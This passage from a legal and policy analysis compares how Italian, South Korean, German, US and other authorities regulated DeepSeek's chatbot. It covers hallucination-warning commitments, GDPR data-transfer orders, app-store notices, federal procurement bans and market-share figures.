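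AGCom was therefore probably right that the Digital Services Act can cover DeepSeek's search function, but this did not give it exclusive control of the case. AGCM pointed out that the Act leaves EU consumer law intact and that the Consumer Code reserves unfair commercial practices to AGCM, even where the same conduct breaks the rules of a regulated sector. It cited a 2018 EU Court of Justice judgment that consumer rules give way only if the sector's rules impose obligations incompatible with them. A duty to warn users clearly about false answers is compatible with the Act, so AGCM could keep the case whether or not DeepSeek is a search engine.

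### The Mistral and Nova AI cases

AGCM opened its case against Mistral on 3 June 2025 and closed it on 17 February 2026, again accepting commitments without finding an infringement. Mistral contested more than DeepSeek had. According to AGCM (2026), Mistral argued that Italian consumer law did not apply before 29 May 2025, when it began to promote its chatbot, Le Chat, in Italy with the telecoms company Iliad. Until then, it said, Italians could access the service, but Mistral was not seeking contracts with them. It also pointed to a help page on hallucinations and to terms of service that popped up on a user's first visit.

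Mistral's new web notice tells users in Italian that Le Chat can make mistakes and that they should check the answers, and it ends with a visible link, "Find out more". Mistral also agreed to translate its whole website, but it did not have to promise technical work on hallucinations. It made every change except the website translation before AGCM closed the case, so AGCM could judge most of the changes in place, whereas it accepted DeepSeek's largely as promises. AGCom again declined to give an opinion. AGCM asked Le Chat the same two questions and then answered with much the same arguments.

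Nova AI, from the Turkish company Scaleup Yazilim Hizmetleri, gives users access to several chatbots through one interface. Besides the warnings about hallucinations, the company committed to AGCM to make clear that Nova AI passes on the chatbots' answers without combining or processing them. Users might otherwise assume that the service compares the answers and catches errors.

AGCM has continued to bring such cases. On 16 November 2026, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Antitrust* reported one against Use AI, a subscription service that offers access to models including DeepSeek's. AGCM is examining the service's information about hallucinations, as well as its free trials, renewals and cancellation rights.

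### Two authorities, one website

AGCM does not mention the Garante's order in its DeepSeek decision. It asked AGCom for an opinion, as the law required, but records no contact with the Garante. Yet the commitments are based on DeepSeek continuing to serve people in Italy, whose data the Garante had ordered it to stop processing.

DeepSeek promised AGCM that its sign-up page would show a warning in Italian before the "Registrati" ("Sign up") button. If someone in Italy presses that button, DeepSeek collects their email address or other account details. DeepSeek can therefore satisfy AGCM by showing the warning and still breach the Garante's order by registering the user.

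DeepSeek could obey both authorities by closing the chatbot to people in Italy. Its promises to AGCM concerned only how it would present the service, so they did not oblige it to keep the service available. If the chatbot had no users in Italy to warn, AGCM would have little reason to impose a fine.

In accepting the commitments, AGCM concluded that the new measures dealt with its concerns under the Consumer Code. It closed the case without deciding whether the old warnings broke consumer law. Its acceptance also does not make the data processing lawful, because AGCM did not examine DeepSeek's legal basis for using personal data and has no power to lift an order that the Garante made under the GDPR.

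The sign-up page states that users accept the privacy policy by registering, but this blanket acceptance does not meet the GDPR's requirement that consent be specific and freely given. Even valid consent could not override the Garante's order.

AGCM still had a reasonable case for acting, because people in Italy were using the chatbot and were better off with a clear warning. But an Italian sign-up page and Italian terms may also give them the impression that the authorities have approved the service, which AGCM could have prevented by mentioning the Garante's order. New users in Italy should now be able to read in Italian that the chatbot's answers may be wrong. However, AGCM did not require DeepSeek to translate its privacy policy, and DeepSeek has not promised AGCM that it will, although the Garante had criticised the company for publishing the policy only in English.

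## How other governments restricted DeepSeek

The Garante tried to stop DeepSeek from processing the data of anyone in Italy. Most other governments chose narrower measures. South Korea's privacy regulator had DeepSeek suspend new downloads while it inspected the service, and Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to consider removing the app. Many governments, including the US government, restricted DeepSeek only for their own staff and systems.

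| Measure | Whom it binds | Legal ground | Can the public use the chatbot? | What DeepSeek changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, January 2025 | DeepSeek | Limitation order under the GDPR | Yes, on the website; the app left the stores | Withdrew the app, later rewrote its privacy policy |
| South Korea, February to April 2025 | DeepSeek | Personal Information Protection Act | Yes; new downloads stopped for ten weeks | Added a training opt-out, an age check and a Korean privacy policy; stopped sending prompts to another company |
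| Berlin, June 2025 | Nobody; Apple and Google decide | Notice under the Digital Services Act | Yes, on the website and in the app | Nothing known |
| US civilian agencies, July 2026 | Federal agencies | Federal supply chain law | Yes | Nothing known |

### South Korea's ten-week suspension

DeepSeek entered the South Korean market on 15 January 2025. By the end of the month, the country's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), had emailed it questions about its data flows, legal basis and transfers abroad. The Garante had asked similar questions, and DeepSeek had replied that EU law did not apply to it. Days later, DeepSeek admitted to the PIPC that it had failed to take Korean privacy law into account when it launched its service globally, according to a January 2026 study by Christakis and Raj.

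On 15 February DeepSeek removed the app from the Korean stores at the PIPC's request. People who already had it could keep using it. DeepSeek also appointed a local representative that month, and the PIPC used the pause to inspect the service.

The most serious finding by South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) was that DeepSeek had sent personal data to several companies in China and the United States without asking users or mentioning the transfers in its privacy policy. Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, an affiliate of TikTok's owner ByteDance, received information about users' devices and the full text of their prompts. DeepSeek said it used Volcano Engine for cloud services, security and interface improvements. The PIPC considered it unnecessary to send whole prompts for those purposes, and DeepSeek stopped sending them on 10 April.

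The PIPC also found that DeepSeek trained its models on prompts and gave users no way to refuse. DeepSeek added an opt-out on 17 March. Its terms barred children under 14, but it did not check anyone's age at sign-up until the PIPC raised the problem.

The privacy policy was available only in Chinese and English and did not explain how or when DeepSeek destroyed personal data. According to the policy, the company collected "keystroke patterns and rhythms", which can help identify people by how they type. DeepSeek told the PIPC that it had drafted this passage before deciding what to collect and had never gathered such data. DeepSeek submitted a corrected policy in Korean on 28 March.

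The PIPC published its findings on 24 April. It recommended that DeepSeek delete the data it had transferred, establish a legal basis for sending data overseas, erase any data it held on children under 14 and strengthen its security. DeepSeek accepted these recommendations, which made them binding under Korean law. The app returned to the app stores on 28 April, just over ten weeks after its removal. DeepSeek then had 60 days to report on its compliance, and the PIPC planned to inspect it at least twice a year.

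The PIPC learned far more than the Garante had, including the name of a company that received users' prompts and the date DeepSeek stopped sending them. But it asked for less on data storage, since the remedies that Christakis and Raj list do not require DeepSeek to move its storage out of China. Deletion is the hardest remedy to verify because Volcano Engine received the data in China, where Korean inspectors have no powers.

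### Berlin's notices to Apple and Google

Several German data protection authorities opened a coordinated inquiry in February 2025, initially to establish whether DeepSeek had an EU representative. On 6 May Berlin's commissioner told DeepSeek to either remove its apps from the German app stores, stop sending data to China or meet the GDPR's conditions for those transfers. DeepSeek did none of these, and on 27 June the commissioner sent notices to Apple and Google under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act. The authorities of Baden-Württemberg, Rhineland-Palatinate and Bremen coordinated the step with Berlin.

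Article 16 requires hosting services to let people report content they consider illegal, and the host then decides what to do about it. The Act's definition of illegal content includes information connected with an unlawful service, so the commissioner could argue that an app is illegal content if the service behind it breaks the GDPR.

The commissioner based the case against DeepSeek's service on the GDPR's data transfer rules. China has no EU adequacy decision, and DeepSeek had not provided "convincing evidence" that users' data was protected at a level essentially equivalent to the EU's, as Article 46 would require. The commissioner added that Chinese authorities have extensive rights to access data and that users cannot effectively enforce their own rights there.

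Apple and Google were sensible targets, because they have large businesses in the EU and DeepSeek has no establishment there. But a notice is only a report. Under Article 16(3), a host can lose its protection from liability by ignoring a notice only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. That might be possible for an advertisement for a banned drug, but it almost certainly is not for DeepSeek's data handling, given the disagreement over whether the transfer rules apply to it at all. Apple and Google kept the app, which was still in their German stores in January 2026.

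The commissioner's case on transfers is somewhat stronger than Christakis and Raj allow. The commissioner alleged that DeepSeek passes data to "Chinese data processors", other companies that handle it on DeepSeek's behalf, and this can count as a transfer. The PIPC had documented one such recipient two months earlier. However, DeepSeek had by then stopped sending it Korean users' prompts, and the stores would have needed evidence about German users.

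Christakis and Raj object more broadly that such notices make private companies judge complex GDPR disputes, and that they could split the single market if national authorities disagree about an app. The first objection seems stronger, because DeepSeek had already split the market itself by withdrawing its app from Italy and leaving it in Germany.

Other European authorities mostly asked questions or warned the public. Luxembourg's authority told people never to enter personal or confidential data into the online chatbot, and the head of the Dutch authority warned that users might be sending other people's data to China without their knowledge. The Irish authority requested information on 29 January 2025 and the French authority announced questions the next day, but neither inquiry has led to a publicly known decision. In February 2025, the European Data Protection Board widened its ChatGPT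 task force to cover other AI services. The authorities can coordinate through the task force, but it has published no findings on DeepSeek.

### The US order to federal agencies

On 20 October 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published a notice about an order against DeepSeek in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. DHS told civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products immediately and to remove any they already had, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026). The order dates from 24 July, according to Nagle's *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (2026), so the public learned of it almost three months later.

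DHS issued its DeepSeek order under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The law has an executive branch council review suppliers that may threaten national security and recommend whether to exclude them. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that DHS then decides for civilian agencies, the Defense Department for military ones and the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence agencies. The DeepSeek order therefore doesn't cover national security systems.

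Unlike the Garante's order, the restriction covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". If an agency has bought a document-search tool that an American firm built on a downloaded DeepSeek model, the agency would apparently have to remove the tool even if it runs entirely on American servers.

Most of DHS's reasons concern DeepSeek's own hosted service. Its servers are in China, where the law gives the state extensive access to companies' infrastructure, and officials' prompts could reveal sensitive information about people or government programmes. DHS also warned that DeepSeek may track users who open an account, and cited research that found critical vulnerabilities in the iPhone app. None of these reasons applies to the document-search tool, for which DHS relies on its statement that the models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".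 This describes only a possibility and is a much weaker case than the one against the hosted chatbot.

Agencies could request an exception within 60 days if they had a "compelling justification", such as an effect on critical work. Counted from 24 July, that period ended on 22 September, four weeks before the notice appeared in the Federal Register. The agencies presumably received the order directly, but a supplier that learned of it from the notice may have been too late to ask a government customer to request an exception.

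Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The US government had also considered the broader measure of adding DeepSeek to the Commerce Department's Entity List, a trade blacklist that would have restricted American companies' dealings with it. In June 2026 it was holding off, according to *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026).

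China objected on the day of the notice. Xinhua's *China slams U.S. ban on DeepSeek AI tools* (2026) quotes the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning, who accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" and promised to protect Chinese companies' rights. Global Times' *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems* (2026) reports a sharper response from the commerce ministry, whose spokesperson called the restrictions discriminatory and contrary to understandings between the two countries' leaders, and threatened "all necessary measures" against any action that substantively harms China's interests.

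### Device bans and the evidence behind them

The October notice added to US restrictions that began before the Garante wrote to DeepSeek. The Navy told its personnel on 24 January 2025 not to use DeepSeek's models "in any capacity". Four days later the Pentagon began blocking the chatbot on its unclassified network, after employees had used it for about two days. In December 2025 Congress restricted DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' national security systems. The provision makes exceptions for national security and research, according to a summary in AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies.

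Device bans also spread quickly among US allies. In February 2025 Australia ordered government bodies to find and remove every DeepSeek product on their systems, and Taiwan, Belgium and the Netherlands also imposed bans. The Czech cybersecurity agency issued a formal warning that obliged operators of critical infrastructure to assess and respond to the risk, and the government then banned DeepSeek in the state administration. South Korean ministries blocked the chatbot on their computers while the PIPC was working to restore it for everyone else.

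Several US states, including Texas and New York, also banned DeepSeek on government equipment. Virginia's order of 11 February 2025 goes further and bars anyone from using it over the state's wireless networks, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Because the order covers public universities, a student could violate it by using DeepSeek on her own phone over campus Wi-Fi, but not over mobile data.

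A government that bans software from its own devices acts much like an employer or a customer. It can ban DeepSeek over a credible risk without showing that the company broke a law, or even that its law applies to the company. A mistaken ban does little harm because staff can use another chatbot. Belgium's minister called her ban "preventive". The Czech agency cited DeepSeek's "unverifiable handling of data", treating the lack of evidence about the company as a reason to exclude it. In the US procedure, the council can also rely on non-public information, and a supplier has only limited recourse after an order, according to Inside Government Contracts.

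The Garante, by contrast, had to identify GDPR breaches in a decision that a court could review. Storing data in China would have been enough to justify a device ban, but it only weakly supported the Garante's finding on security. Other evidence that mattered to the Garante, such as DeepSeek's lack of an EU representative, would matter little to a government deciding which apps to allow on its phones.

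India's finance ministry advised its staff in January 2025 to avoid both ChatGPT and DeepSeek on office devices because they could expose confidential documents, a security concern that was not specific to China. India's IT minister nevertheless suggested hosting DeepSeek's models on Indian servers after security checks. That would keep users' text in India but would not address DHS's concern that the models themselves might be unsafe.

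### What the adoption figures can show

Christakis and Raj conclude that the restrictions "at least partially" held DeepSeek back in the West but did not slow its growth worldwide. They cite a figure from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, rose by 960% in the nine months after R1's release.

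This figure is little help in judging the measures in Italy, South Korea or Berlin, which concerned the chatbot and did not restrict downloads of the models. It is also not a count of users, because one developer may download a model many times and a single copy can serve thousands of people. Growth also looks large when it starts from a low base, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* concluded that DeepSeek still lagged behind American models in adoption.

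Microsoft's estimates of DeepSeek's market share, published in January 2026, come closer to measuring use:

| Country | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| China | 89% |
| Belarus | 56% |
| Cuba | 49% |
| Russia | 43% |
| Iran | 25% |
| Syria | 23% |
| Ethiopia | 18% |
| Zimbabwe | 17% |

Microsoft found low adoption of DeepSeek in North America and Europe, where governments had been most active in restricting it. But the countries in the table differ from Western ones in other ways. American AI services are restricted or unavailable in several of them, DeepSeek is free, and it comes preinstalled on some Chinese phones. Microsoft also competes with DeepSeek and has an interest in how governments interpret these numbers, although that does not make its estimates wrong.

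The published shares cannot be used to isolate the effect of a ban. That would require comparing use before and after the ban, preferably against a similar country without one, such as Italy against Spain in early 2025. But DeepSeek's share was low across a region where most people could freely use it, so competition from ChatGPT and other established chatbots probably explains more of this than the bans do.

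Government device bans may still have led some private employers to restrict DeepSeek. After Australia's ban, the telecoms companies Telstra, Optus and TPG barred it from work devices, and Toyota and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries did the same in Japan after the government there restricted it. But these companies may have shared their governments' security concerns and might have acted anyway.

### Why DeepSeek cooperated more in South Korea

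Christakis and Raj attribute DeepSeek's cooperation in South Korea partly to the PIPC's reputation. In a case involving the payment service Kakao Pay, the PIPC had ordered the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. But the Garante also had a reputation, having blocked ChatGPT and announced its fine against OpenAI only five weeks before it first wrote to DeepSeek. The PIPC also could not easily have enforced an order to destroy models held in China.

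South Korea's stricter rules on local representatives have also been suggested as a reason for DeepSeek's response there, but they are a poor explanation because the country strengthened them only in April 2025. By then DeepSeek had already admitted its failings, appointed a representative and made most of its changes. Under the stricter rules, a foreign company with a business unit in South Korea must appoint that unit, whereas the GDPR allows a company to hire an outside firm, as DeepSeek later did in Vienna.

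Their third suggestion is that South Korea may have mattered more to DeepSeek commercially than any single European country. This is plausible, but they offer no figures on users or revenue to support it, and the EU as a whole is a far larger market. The argument is stronger when combined with the difference in how the two systems are organised. The PIPC could settle the matter for all of South Korea. In Europe DeepSeek had no lead authority, so an agreement with the Garante would have left regulators in Berlin, Dublin and elsewhere free to continue.

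The authorities' demands probably mattered at least as much. The PIPC set out specific changes, did not restrict existing users and let the app return once DeepSeek accepted its terms. Berlin's regulator wanted DeepSeek to remove its app from the stores or resolve the much harder problem of sending data to China. DeepSeek also cooperated with European authorities when they made more limited requests. It appointed an EU representative within a week of the Greek authority's ruling and negotiated with AGCM over its hallucination warnings.

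This does not explain DeepSeek's first replies, since the Garante and the PIPC had both only asked questions at that point. Christakis and Raj note that the company reportedly had fewer than 200 employees and faced inquiries from many countries at once, so its letter to the Garante may simply have been hasty. DeepSeek may also have learned from the Garante's ban, which was announced on 30 January, the day before DeepSeek's conciliatory answer to the PIPC.

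DeepSeek let Korean users keep their prompts out of training from March 2025, but in December its privacy policy still offered Europeans no clear equivalent. It had already built the feature, so it could presumably have extended it to them easily. Korea's PIPC had examined users' choice over training in its inspection, while Italy's Garante had not ordered an opt-out.
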